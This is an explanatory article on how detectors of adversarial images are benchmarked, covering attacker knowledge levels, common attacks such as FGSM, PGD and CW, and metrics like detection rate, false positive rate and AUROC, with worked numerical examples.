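# How detectors of adversarial images are benchmarked under white-box, grey-box and transfer attacks

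## What detectors do and what attackers are assumed to know

An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that an image-recognition network mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. A detector is a test meant to identify such images and reject them before anyone acts on the network's answer. Researchers benchmark detectors by making adversarial examples, mixing them with ordinary images and counting how many of each the detector flags. The results depend heavily on what the person making the adversarial examples knew. A detector may catch nearly every image made without knowledge of it, but almost none made by someone who has studied it.

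### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

The classifier, which is the network being protected, takes an image x and returns a probability for each class. Its answer, C(x), is the class with the highest probability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to a natural, or unaltered, image x but is classified differently, so that C(x′) ≠ C(x). In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. For example, the classifier must label a photograph of a truck "frog", not just anything other than "truck".

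Researchers use several measures, called norms, of how close two images are. L0 counts the pixels that changed, L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Which of two alterations counts as larger can depend on the norm. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, which commonly run from 0 to 255. Changing one value by 100 gives an L0 of 1 and a distance of 100 in each of the other norms. Changing every value by 2 gives an L0 of 1,024, an L1 of 6,144 and an L2 of about 111, but an L∞ of only 2.

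The attack budget, ε, is the largest distance allowed between the original image x and the altered image x′, so ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε in the stated norm. An early version appears in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013), which is mainly about malicious PDF files. The paper sets a maximum distance between a file and its altered version, then raises it step by step to simulate attackers with more freedom. Some tests have no fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner report the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example they can find, so a defence scores better if it increases that distance.

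### Scores, thresholds and types of detector

A detector gives each image a score and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. It does not have to find the right label, and Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, use this to distinguish detectors from defences that try to make the classifier answer correctly despite the attack. Carlini and Wagner write that researchers turned to detection because those other defences kept failing. A stricter threshold catches more adversarial images but also rejects more clean ones. The designer can set the threshold without any adversarial examples. For instance, He, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, chose thresholds at which their detector, BEYOND, wrongly flags 5% of clean images.

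Supervised detectors learn from both clean images and adversarial examples, while unsupervised detectors learn from clean images only. The adversarial examples give a supervised detector specific traits to detect, but it may learn only the traits of the attacks in its training set.

The most direct design is a second network trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Its input can be the image or the activations of the classifier's intermediate layers. One variant instead gives the classifier an extra output class for adversarial images.

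Detectors based on feature statistics compare the classifier's internal response to an image with its responses to training images. They may measure the density of training images around the new one, the distribution of distances to its nearest neighbours (local intrinsic dimensionality), or its distance from the centre of a class, adjusted for the spread of the features (Mahalanobis distance).

Other detectors change the input and measure the effect. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes feature squeezing as smoothing the image or reducing its number of colour levels, then comparing the classifier's probabilities before and after. These changes leave a photograph's content intact, so a large shift in the probabilities is suspicious. MagNet uses the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The autoencoder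 is trained only on clean images, and MagNet classifies an image as adversarial if the error is large.

Prediction-consistency detectors compare predictions for several versions of the same image. BEYOND makes 50 altered copies of the input, uses a second network to label them, and counts how many of those labels match the classifier's label for the input. It also checks whether the second network's internal representations of the copies are similar to its representation of the original. The detector families overlap, since feature squeezing also checks whether predictions are consistent.

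### How KD+BU works

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed a detector that later benchmarks have tested repeatedly. It combines kernel density with a dropout measure that they call Bayesian uncertainty (KD+BU). They start from the idea that natural images of a class occupy a thin region, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel patterns. An adversarial change that gets a truck classified as a frog does not make the image look like a frog, so it should push the image off the truck manifold without moving it fully into the frog region.

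The altered image may end up far from the frog region, where a distance measure should detect it. It may also end up close to both that region and the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier's answer should be unstable. Feinman and colleagues consider a third case especially difficult, in which the image sits in a "pocket" near the frog region but well away from the boundary.

Kernel density supplies the measure of distance. The detector takes φ(x), the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer, and compares them with the activations of every training image in the class t that the classifier has just predicted:

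KD(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²), summed over the training images xᵢ of class t.

Each training image adds to the sum an amount that ranges from almost 1, if its activations are nearly identical to the input's, to almost 0, if they are distant. The bandwidth σ sets how close counts as near. If σ is too small, the estimated density is close to zero even between neighbouring training images, and if it is too large, all inputs get similar densities. The true class is unknown, so the comparison uses the predicted one, and a truck misclassified as a frog is compared with the training images of frogs.

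The uncertainty measure relies on dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of the network. Normally dropout stops once training ends. KD+BU keeps it running, passes the same image through the network T = 50 times, and computes how much the resulting probability vectors ŷ vary:

U(x) = (mean of ‖ŷ‖²) − ‖mean of ŷ‖².

If all 50 passes give the same probabilities, U is 0. If 25 passes give "truck" a probability of 1 and the other 25 give "frog" a probability of 1, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. Feinman and colleagues expect adversarial images to have low density, high uncertainty or both.

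A logistic regression, a weighted formula with an S-shaped output, combines the two measurements into one score. Feinman and colleagues fit its weights on adversarial examples from four attacks, so Aldahdooh and colleagues class KD+BU as supervised. Feinman and colleagues describe the method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm", but this is true only of the two measurements. The images that count as clean in the test include some with random noise of about the same size as the adversarial changes, so a detector that reacted to any disturbance would flag many images it should pass.

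Not every benchmark of "Feinman's detector" tests density and dropout uncertainty in combination. Aldahdooh and colleagues do, but they retrain the combined detector for each attack. Carlini and Wagner treat the two measures as separate detectors, each with its own threshold, so their findings apply only indirectly to the combined detector.

### Knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the detector

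Attackers differ in how much they know about the classifier and about the detector. For each, an attacker may know the architecture, the trained weights, the training data, or only the outputs. Aldahdooh and colleagues list the two kinds of knowledge separately, and much of the confusion over labels such as "white-box" and "grey-box" comes from combining them.

Carlini and Wagner define three attackers by what they know of the detector. The zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier and does not suspect that a detector exists. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the classifier and the detector, including the detector's parameters. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. If the classifier and detector are separate models, this attacker still has the whole classifier, because Carlini and Wagner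 want to measure how much security the detector adds. If a single network both classifies and detects, the attacker has no access to it.

Attacks on the kernel density detector differ according to what the attacker knows. A zero-knowledge attacker targets only the classifier and does not control the density of the finished image. A perfect-knowledge attacker can compute the density at every step and adjust the image to raise it. A limited-knowledge attacker has to make their own density estimate. In Carlini and Wagner's test, the defender used 95% of the training images and the attacker had the remaining 5%. Against dropout uncertainty, even a perfect-knowledge attacker does not know which units the detector will switch off on its next run.

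Carlini and Wagner credit their scheme to Biggio and colleagues, whose paper has only two attackers, one with perfect knowledge of the classifier and one with limited knowledge of it, since the paper has no separate detector. Carlini and Wagner in effect applied this distinction to the detector and added a third attacker who does not know the detector exists.

The table sets their attackers beside the labels in two other papers.

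| Known of the classifier | Known of the detector | Carlini and Wagner | Yu and colleagues | Aldahdooh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Nothing | Zero-knowledge | Grey-box | White-box, zero knowledge |
| Everything | Type and training method | Limited-knowledge (separate detector) | No label | White-box, limited knowledge |
| Everything | Everything | Perfect-knowledge | White-box | White-box, perfect knowledge |
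| Training data, not architecture | Nothing | No label | No label | Grey-box, zero knowledge |
| Answers only | Nothing | No label | Black-box | Black-box, zero knowledge |

### The several meanings of "grey-box"

Yu and colleagues call an attack grey-box when the attacker has full access to the classifier but takes no account of the defence. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (Li, Wang and Wu, 2020) uses the term in the same way, as do He and colleagues. All three papers call an attack white-box only when the attacker also knows the detector. Aldahdooh and colleagues use "grey-box" to describe what the attacker knows about the classifier. Their grey-box attacker has the training data but not the architecture, and builds a stand-in network to attack instead.

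Suppose an attacker uses the classifier's weights to compute adversarial images, ignoring the detector, and then tests the images on KD+BU. Aldahdooh and colleagues would call this a white-box test, while He and colleagues would call it grey-box. Aldahdooh and colleagues assume in all their experiments that the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Comparing their white-box figures with those of He and colleagues would therefore mean comparing attackers who ignore the detector with attackers who try to evade it.

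Surveys define these terms in still other ways. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a grey-box attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, which nearly reverses the definition of Aldahdooh and colleagues. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses "grey-box" for any level of knowledge between full and minimal, and its definition of white-box is broad enough to include attacks adapted to a defence. *Wild Patterns* (2017) uses "zero-knowledge" differently, for black-box attacks by someone who lacks substantial knowledge of the classifier itself and learns by sending it queries. Carlini and Wagner also call their limited-knowledge attack "black-box", although the attacker may know every weight of the classifier.

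Recent papers still differ on whether "white-box" includes knowledge of the detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) gives its white-box attacker the detector's decision rule, while *VoteAlign* (2026) uses the term for access to the target model and treats whether the attack accounts for the detector as a separate question. The terms "detector-unaware" and "detector-aware" avoid this ambiguity. In a detector-unaware attack, the attacker does not know of the detector and targets only the classifier. A detector-aware attack, which many papers call adaptive, tries to fool the classifier and pass the detector at the same time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker must build an adaptive attack after the designer has completely specified the defence. If the designer then repairs the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive.

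Researchers disagree about whether benchmarks should include detector-unaware attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) finds "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. According to the same paper, Carlini and Wagner included that attacker only to show that some detectors fail even against so weak an opponent, and they regret not having made this explicit. A detector that misses detector-unaware attacks will hardly stop an informed attacker, but catching them doesn't show that it would.

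### Three uses of "transfer"

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Carlini and Wagner note that this can happen even when the networks were trained with different methods and on different data. An attacker who cannot inspect a classifier can therefore train a surrogate model, craft adversarial examples against it, and use them on the real target. In the procedure Biggio and colleagues describe, the attacker collects data from the same source as the defender's and, where possible, labels it with the target's outputs so that the surrogate learns to imitate the target.

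A transfer attack can also use images built against one detector to evade another. The attacker may have the real classifier and lack only the detector, as in Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge setting. The attacker then trains a substitute detector, builds images that fool the classifier and pass the substitute, and tries them on the real detector. This attack takes detection into account, whereas one built only on a substitute classifier may ignore it. Both are called transfer tests, but a good result in one implies little about the other.

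In its remaining sense, "transfer" means reusing a detector under new conditions. Its owner may train it on some attacks and apply it to others, which *FeatureLens* (2025) tests as "across attack generalization". The owner may also replace the classifier and want to keep the detector. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses this second problem, which affects any detector that reads a classifier's internal layers. For example, the densities in KD+BU come from the last hidden layer of one particular network. In a new network, that layer may have a different number of units, which respond to different things.

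Vashagh and Razavi-Far argue that matching the number of units is not enough, because a detector also depends on how the internal signals relate to one another. Their method condenses the signals from several stages of the classifier into a few short vectors and trains a graph network, which models relations between items, to separate clean from adversarial images. To move the detector to a new classifier, they freeze the graph network and train only the part that translates the new classifier's signals into the form the old detector takes as input. The old classifier keeps running alongside the new one as a reference for that translation. They test this on three swaps, including one from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, which have quite different designs. Their final tests use detector-aware attacks rather than transferred ones, although the detector itself has been transferred.

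## The attacks used to build test sets

The attack used to generate a benchmark's adversarial images affects the detector's results. Some attacks use the whole perturbation budget to push an image as far into a wrong class as they can, while others stop at the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The resulting images differ in how large the change is, where it falls, and how much confidence the classifier assigns to the wrong class. Some detectors pick up on each of these properties, while others miss it. In their standard forms, all the attacks described here are detector-unaware.

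### One-step and iterative gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which dates from 2014, works on the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right label. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget ε in the harmful direction, in a single step:

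x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x, y)),

where ℓ is the loss and y the correct label. Almost every value therefore changes by exactly ε, and the change resembles faint noise across the whole image.

The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within the budget, and moves the image back to the nearest permitted one whenever a step exceeds the budget. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. FGSM reduced the classifier's accuracy from 89.11% to 14.45%, BIM to 1.9% and PGD to 0.78%. BIM and PGD keep raising the loss for the remaining steps after the label changes, which usually makes the classifier more confident in its wrong answer.

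### A worked example with a linear classifier

A classifier with three inputs shows why attacks end at different points. It computes the score f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 0.7 and labels the input "truck" if the score is positive and "frog" if it is negative, so the boundary between the classes lies where the score is 0. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) has a score of 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.7 = 0.2 and is labelled "truck".

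FGSM with ε = 0.06 lowers the first and third values by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06, which gives (0.44, 0.26, 0.04). The score drops by 0.06 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.24, to −0.04, and the answer becomes "frog". A budget of 0.05 would have brought the score to exactly 0, but FGSM always uses the full budget, so it goes past the boundary. Given enough steps, BIM and PGD would end at the same point, because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. They do better than FGSM on real networks, where the gradient changes with the input.

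An attack that minimises the L2 distance instead changes each value in proportion to its weight. The shortest change that reaches the boundary has length 0.2/√(2² + 1² + 1²) = 0.2/√6, or about 0.08, while the FGSM change has length 0.06 × √3, or about 0.10. The shortest change brings the score to 0, a tie. Making it 2% longer brings the score to −0.004, which is just enough for the image to be classified as "frog".

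Both altered inputs fool the classifier, but a detector may catch one and miss the other. Suppose the detector blurs the input slightly, which raises the score by 0.01. The minimum-change input goes from −0.004 to 0.006 and the answer returns to "truck", so the detector flags it. The FGSM input goes from −0.04 to −0.03 and remains a "frog", so it passes. A detector that measures the size of the alteration is better at catching the FGSM input, because its change is larger.

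Aldahdooh and colleagues found a similar split on CIFAR-10 when the budget for BIM images rose from 8 to 16. The detection rate of feature squeezing, which also smooths the image, fell from 8.74% to 0.34%, while that of KD+BU, retrained for each attack, rose from 84.47% to 99.55%. They explain that the squeezers suit only small distortions, and they attribute the success of KD+BU to low density and high uncertainty. Low density seems the more likely cause, since squeezing hardly changed the model's wrong predictions.

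### Minimum-change attacks and confidence

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extends the shortest-route calculation to neural networks. The attack treats the network as linear near the current image, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the total change by 2%, as in the example, because the steps often end on the boundary itself. DeepFool's changes were roughly three to five times smaller than FGSM's on small images, and 13 to 25 times smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) cautions that DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest possible change.

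Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, combine distance and misclassification in one objective. The L2 version of their attack, usually called CW, minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ).

Here t is the wrong class the attacker has chosen, and Z stands for the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The first term is the size of the change. The second term shrinks as the logit for t rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops shrinking once t leads by κ. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still produces the chosen label.

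With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as class t is barely ahead, producing a low-confidence adversarial example, while a larger κ produces a high-confidence one. In the linear example, where the score is the lead of "truck" over "frog", κ = 0.1 requires a score of −0.1, so the shortest change grows from about 0.08 to 0.3/√6, or about 0.12. Raising κ therefore moves the test images further past the boundary without changing the rest of the attack. If a detector catches the images at κ = 0 but misses them at higher values, it was relying on their closeness to the boundary. Researchers also use high-confidence examples to test whether an attack on one network carries over to another.

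A value of κ means little without the scale of the logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the logits had an average L1 norm of 482 in a network trained with defensive distillation, a method meant to resist attacks, compared with 5.8 in the ordinary network. A gap between logits that is large in the ordinary network would be trivial in the distilled one, so two benchmarks with the same κ may use images of very different confidence.

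Minimum-change attacks also leave a different pattern in the pixels. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that uses CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to compare each image with phrases such as "An image with noise". The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so 50% amounts to guessing. On one classifier, the detector's AUROC exceeded 99% for FGSM, BIM and PGD, but was about 78% for CW and DeepFool. A simpler detector, which estimates noise with wavelets, fell from 99.64% on FGSM to 50.48% on CW.

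Krakover and colleagues found that the changes made by CW and DeepFool follow the edges of objects, whereas those made by the other attacks look like random noise. This probably explains part of the gap. But CW and DeepFool also try to make their changes as small as possible, while FGSM, BIM and PGD had a budget of 8/255, so the comparison does not separate the effect of shape from that of size.

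### Sparse attacks

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) limits the number of altered pixels, not the size of each alteration. It uses gradients to estimate which pair of pixels would most raise the target class's score and lower the others, changes that pair, and repeats. In the linear example, a sparse attack would alter only the first value, which has the largest weight, lowering it by slightly more than 0.1. JSMA does not always find the smallest set of pixels that would work. On CIFAR-10 with randomly chosen target classes, the better of two JSMA versions changed 58 pixels on average, while Carlini and Wagner's own L0 attack changed 13.

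A sparse attack leaves a handful of pixels with extreme values. Feature squeezing includes a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and so tends to erase isolated outliers. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, feature squeezing caught 78.18% of JSMA images and MagNet caught 0.5%. JSMA is rare in tests on large photographs because it compares pairs of pixels, which Carlini and Wagner estimated would take about 2³⁶ operations for a single step on ImageNet.

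### Query attacks and spatial transformations

Some attacks use only the classifier's outputs, not its gradients. Square Attack places square patches of colour at random positions, within the budget, and uses the classifier's scores to find patches that bring the image closer to misclassification. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label. It is one of a group of attacks that find the boundary between two labels and then reduce the distance to the original image.

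HopSkipJump leaves its images close to the decision boundary, so a detector that checks whether the classifier's answers are unstable should do well against it. Feature squeezing caught 84.16% of these images on CIFAR-10. Aldahdooh and colleagues expected KD+BU to do well too because it measures uncertainty, but it caught only 28.03%. They attribute this to the images having low dropout uncertainty, even though they are close to the boundary.

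Spatial attacks rotate or shift the whole image, so they add no noise for a detector to find. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* describes a CIFAR-10 car that a classifier labels "dog" after a rotation of at most 30° and a shift of at most 3 pixels. Benchmarks limit the angle and the size of the shift rather than a pixel norm, because shifting an image by one pixel can change thousands of values by large amounts while looking almost the same to a person. On CIFAR-10, MagNet caught 2.32% of the images made by spatial attacks, while the detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality caught 94.23%.

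### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack because researchers often overestimated the robustness of classifiers by testing them with badly tuned attacks. PGD, for instance, normally uses a fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that its loss levels off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a misleading guide to its strength. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a large step size and halves it when progress stalls, each time resuming from the best image so far.

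AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD, a minimum-change attack called FAB, and Square Attack. One version of APGD uses the usual loss, and the other uses an alternative that is less prone to vanishing gradients. Each run of the gradient attacks takes 100 steps, and Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries per image. AutoAttack counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 classifiers and, in all but two cases, found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%.

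This scoring rule suits testing classifiers better than testing detectors. Once one attack has fooled the classifier, the other three cannot change the result for that image. A test set labelled "AutoAttack" may therefore consist largely of APGD images, particularly when the classifier has no defence of its own. AutoAttack's strength against classifiers also does not make its images hard to detect. Krakover and colleagues obtained nearly the same AUROC for AutoAttack as for PGD.

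### Norm, budget and number of steps

A test description should include the attack's norm and budget as well as its name, because detection rates can depend on all three. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and also with an L1 budget of 10, both on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Feature squeezing caught 8.2% of the L∞ images and 70.7% of the L1 images, while KD+BU caught 92.27% and 9.67%, respectively. The L∞ budget allowed almost ten times as much total change, since changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an L1 distance of about 96.

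The size of the perturbation budget can matter as much as the norm. MagNet caught 0.72% of FGSM images on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, 3.11% at ε = 16 and 100% at ε = 32. Raising ε from 8 to 32 helped the attacker little, reducing the classifier's accuracy only from 14.45% to 11.25%. A benchmark that used only the largest value would make MagNet look perfect. MagNet's 94.04% detection rate on Square Attack should also be interpreted cautiously, because Aldahdooh and colleagues ran that attack with budgets of 32 to 80.

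A budget also needs a unit, because programs often rescale images before passing them to a network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far adjust their limits so that 8/255 still refers to the original pixels. They use 10 steps of PGD to train detectors and 20 to test them, each of size 2/255. Ten steps are enough to cross the permitted range, from 8/255 below the original value to 8/255 above it. Other attacks can fail on many images if they run for too few steps. Carlini and Wagner ran up to 10,000 steps for each value of c when they compared objectives, and their finished attacks succeeded on every image. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack for 200 iterations, and their CIFAR-10 classifier still classified 20.95% of images correctly.

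Image files normally store pixel values as whole numbers, but attacks compute with fractions, so their results must be rounded. Rounding rarely affects FGSM at a large budget, but it can undo a minimum-change attack, whose images barely cross the decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore count a success only after rounding, and adjust single pixel values if the rounded image no longer fools the classifier.

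### Targets and unsuccessful attacks

An untargeted attack can push an image into whichever wrong class is closest, so it generally needs a smaller change than a targeted attack. On ImageNet, the CW attack's average L2 distance was 0.32 for untargeted attacks, 0.96 for a random target and 2.22 for the least likely class. FGSM found an untargeted example for every image, but reached a random target for only 2% of them. Carlini and Wagner used only targeted attacks in their 2017 tests of detectors, and left out FGSM and JSMA because they considered them too weak. Aldahdooh and colleagues used only untargeted attacks, because these need smaller changes, succeed more often and transfer better to other networks.

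A fixed-budget attack usually fails on some images, and the benchmark must keep or drop these failures. Suppose FGSM alters 1,000 images and fools the classifier on 230. A detector flags 207 of those 230 and 77 of the 770 failures. Its detection rate is 90% counting only successful attacks, but 28.4% counting all altered images. The first figure measures the share of harmful images the detector stops, and the second measures how well it recognises any attempted attack.

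Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks. *VoteAlign* does the same and also requires that the classifier was right before the attack. This second condition matters most for inaccurate classifiers. The Tiny-ImageNet classifier that Aldahdooh and colleagues use is right on only 65% of clean images, so without the condition a benchmark could count an image as a successful attack although the classifier had already mislabelled it. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack that accepts any wrong label does not need to change such images. An unaltered image would count as adversarial, and no detector could distinguish it from a clean one.

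The images that remain after filtering depend on both the attack and the classifier. The CIFAR-10 classifier was still right on 52.57% of rotated and shifted images, so the detection rates for that attack describe fewer than half of the images. *VoteAlign* uses the same filtered images for every detector, so the comparison between detectors is fair, but different attacks are not comparable because each fools the classifier on a different selection of images. The attack success rate, the share of altered images that fool the classifier, shows how much of the original set a detection rate covers.

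### Attacks in papers from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly use attacks from 2020 or earlier. *AdvScan* (2026), which detects adversarial images from a device's power consumption, tests on FGSM, PGD and CW, which it describes as common attacks. *FeatureLens* adds DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes MI-FGSM, an iterative form of FGSM with momentum, and an attack called Flow. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) uses four older attacks on CIFAR images. On ImageNet, it uses Diff-PGD, which combines PGD with an image generator.

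| Paper | Fixed-budget gradient attacks | Minimum-change attacks | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FeatureLens* | FGSM, PGD | CW | DAmageNet |
| *AdvScan* | FGSM, PGD | CW | None |
| Krakover and colleagues | FGSM, BIM, PGD | CW, DeepFool | AutoAttack, Square |
| *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* | FGSM, BIM | CW, DeepFool | Diff-PGD |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | FGSM, PGD, APGD-style, CW-style | None | None |
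| *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* | PGD, MI-FGSM | CW | AutoAttack, Flow |
| *VoteAlign* | PGD, APGD | None | AutoAttack |

PGD appears in six of the seven papers, some form of CW in six, FGSM in five and AutoAttack in three. None of the papers lists JSMA, HopSkipJump or rotation, so evidence on how detectors handle those attacks comes mainly from older studies. Perturbation budgets vary, with 8/255 in two of the papers and 3/255 in *VoteAlign*.

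The same name can also cover different attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's "CW-style" attack compares logits as CW does, but it takes 40 steps within a fixed L∞ budget and does not look for the smallest change. They call their other adaptation "APGD-style" because it differs from AutoAttack's version. Both adaptations add a term for evading the detector.

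## How detection is scored

Researchers score a detector by counting four outcomes. An adversarial image that the detector flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it misses is a false negative (FN). A clean image that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). *RAID* (2020), which proposes a detector, gives the two basic scores as

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN),

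false positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN).

Accuracy, the share of all images that the detector classifies correctly, combines the detection rate and the false positive rate (FPR). Carlini and Wagner warn that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless. If half of the test images are adversarial, a detector that catches 20% of them and flags no clean images has 60% accuracy, and so does one that catches 90% and flags 70% of the clean images. On CIFAR-10, two detectors trained on adversarial examples needed an FPR of 40% to catch 70% of attacks. Carlini and Wagner regard this result as a failure, although it would give 65% accuracy on a balanced test set. They ask researchers to report both rates and, if possible, to give the detection rate at 1% FPR.

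### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 images, 100 of which are adversarial. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate flags 90 of the adversarial images and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only about 15% of the 585 flagged images are adversarial.

Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, and it depends on how common attacks are. On 5,000 adversarial and 5,000 clean images, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% FPR would correctly flag 4,500 images and wrongly flag 250, for a precision of about 95%. Precision measured on a balanced benchmark like this does not carry over to a system that is rarely attacked. Detection rate and FPR do not depend on how common attacks are, because the first is computed only from adversarial images and the second only from clean ones.

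When attacks are rare, lowering the FPR raises precision more than catching the last few attacks does. Catching all 100 adversarial images at 5% FPR would raise precision only to 17%. Cutting the FPR to 1% while still catching 90 would leave 99 false alarms and raise precision to 48%.

### Detection rate at a fixed false positive rate

To report detection at 1% or 5% FPR, researchers choose the threshold that flags that share of clean images, then count the adversarial images above it. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, set the threshold with n clean images that they did not use to build the detector. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position

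k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the desired FPR and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 clean images and α = 5%, the threshold is the 951st score, which leaves 49 scores above it.

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) on new images can differ from its target. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Aldahdooh and colleagues set MagNet's target FPR to 1% and measured 0.2%. They set the target for feature squeezing to 5% and measured 5.27%. Comparisons should use the measured rate, which depends on few images when it is low, since 1% of 1,000 clean images is only 10.

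A detection rate at one FPR describes performance at a single threshold. A detector that does well at 5% FPR may catch few adversarial images at 1%, so some papers report both.

### AUROC and FPR at 95% detection

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every threshold, and AUROC, the ranking probability used earlier, is the area under it. For a random adversarial image x′, a random clean image x and a detector score s,

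AUROC = P(s(x′) > s(x)), with ties counting as half.

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) uses AUROC because it requires no choice of threshold. The right threshold depends on how a user weighs missed attacks against false alarms, which a researcher cannot know in advance. But AUROC gives equal weight to every FPR from 0% to 100%, although few users would accept one above 10%. The part of the curve below 5% FPR can contribute at most 5 of the 100 possible percentage points to the AUROC.

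Another summary fixes the detection rate instead. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) reports the FPR at the threshold that catches 95% of adversarial images, often written FPR95. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%.

Two hypothetical detectors show how far these metrics can diverge. Detector A scores 80% of adversarial images above every clean image but cannot distinguish the other 20% from clean ones. Detector B scores every adversarial image above 90% of clean images but below the other 10%.

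| Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% |
| Detection rate at 1% FPR | 80.2% | 0% |
| Detection rate at 5% FPR | 81% | 0% |
| FPR at 95% detection | 75% | 10% |

Detector B catches nothing until its threshold falls below the scores of those unusual clean images, so it is useless at an FPR of 5%, although its AUROC is as good as A's. B does better than A on FPR95, because A has to flag most clean images to catch 95% of attacks.

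Similar gaps occur in practice. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the detector in *Learning to Verify* had an AUROC of 71.5% against one attack but caught only 2.4% of the adversarial images at 5% FPR, fewer than the 5% that random flagging would have caught. Granese and colleagues tested KD+BU on CIFAR-10 with L1 attacks built on two loss functions. One set of attacks was easier to detect than the other by AUROC (74.3% versus 70.0%) but harder by FPR95 (92.3% versus 88.6%).

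### Detectors compared at different false positive rates

Any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more images, so detection rates are comparable only at a similar false positive rate (FPR). Aldahdooh and colleagues set the FPR to 5% for feature squeezing, 1% or 5% for MagNet depending on the dataset, and 10% for three detectors that read the classifier's internal layers (DNR, SFAD and NIC). Their tables give the FPR beside each detection rate, but highlight a top three for each attack despite these differences.

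Detectors with similar detection rates can have different false positive rates (FPRs), so detection rates alone are not enough to compare them. Against FGSM on MNIST with a budget of 32, feature squeezing caught 97.8% of adversarial images and SFAD caught 97.76%, but SFAD flagged twice as many clean images. MagNet and NIC both caught 100%, but MagNet's FPR was 0.2% and NIC's was 10.12%.

Aldahdooh and colleagues retrained KD+BU for each attack without fixing its false positive rate (FPR), so the FPR ranged from 0% to 17.09%. This makes the detector's results hard to compare across attacks. When the FGSM budget on MNIST rose from 32 to 80, its detection rate fell from 85.54% to 49.03%, but its FPR also fell, from 3.46% to 0.17%. The adversarial images may have become harder to detect, or the retrained detector may have flagged fewer images, both clean and adversarial.

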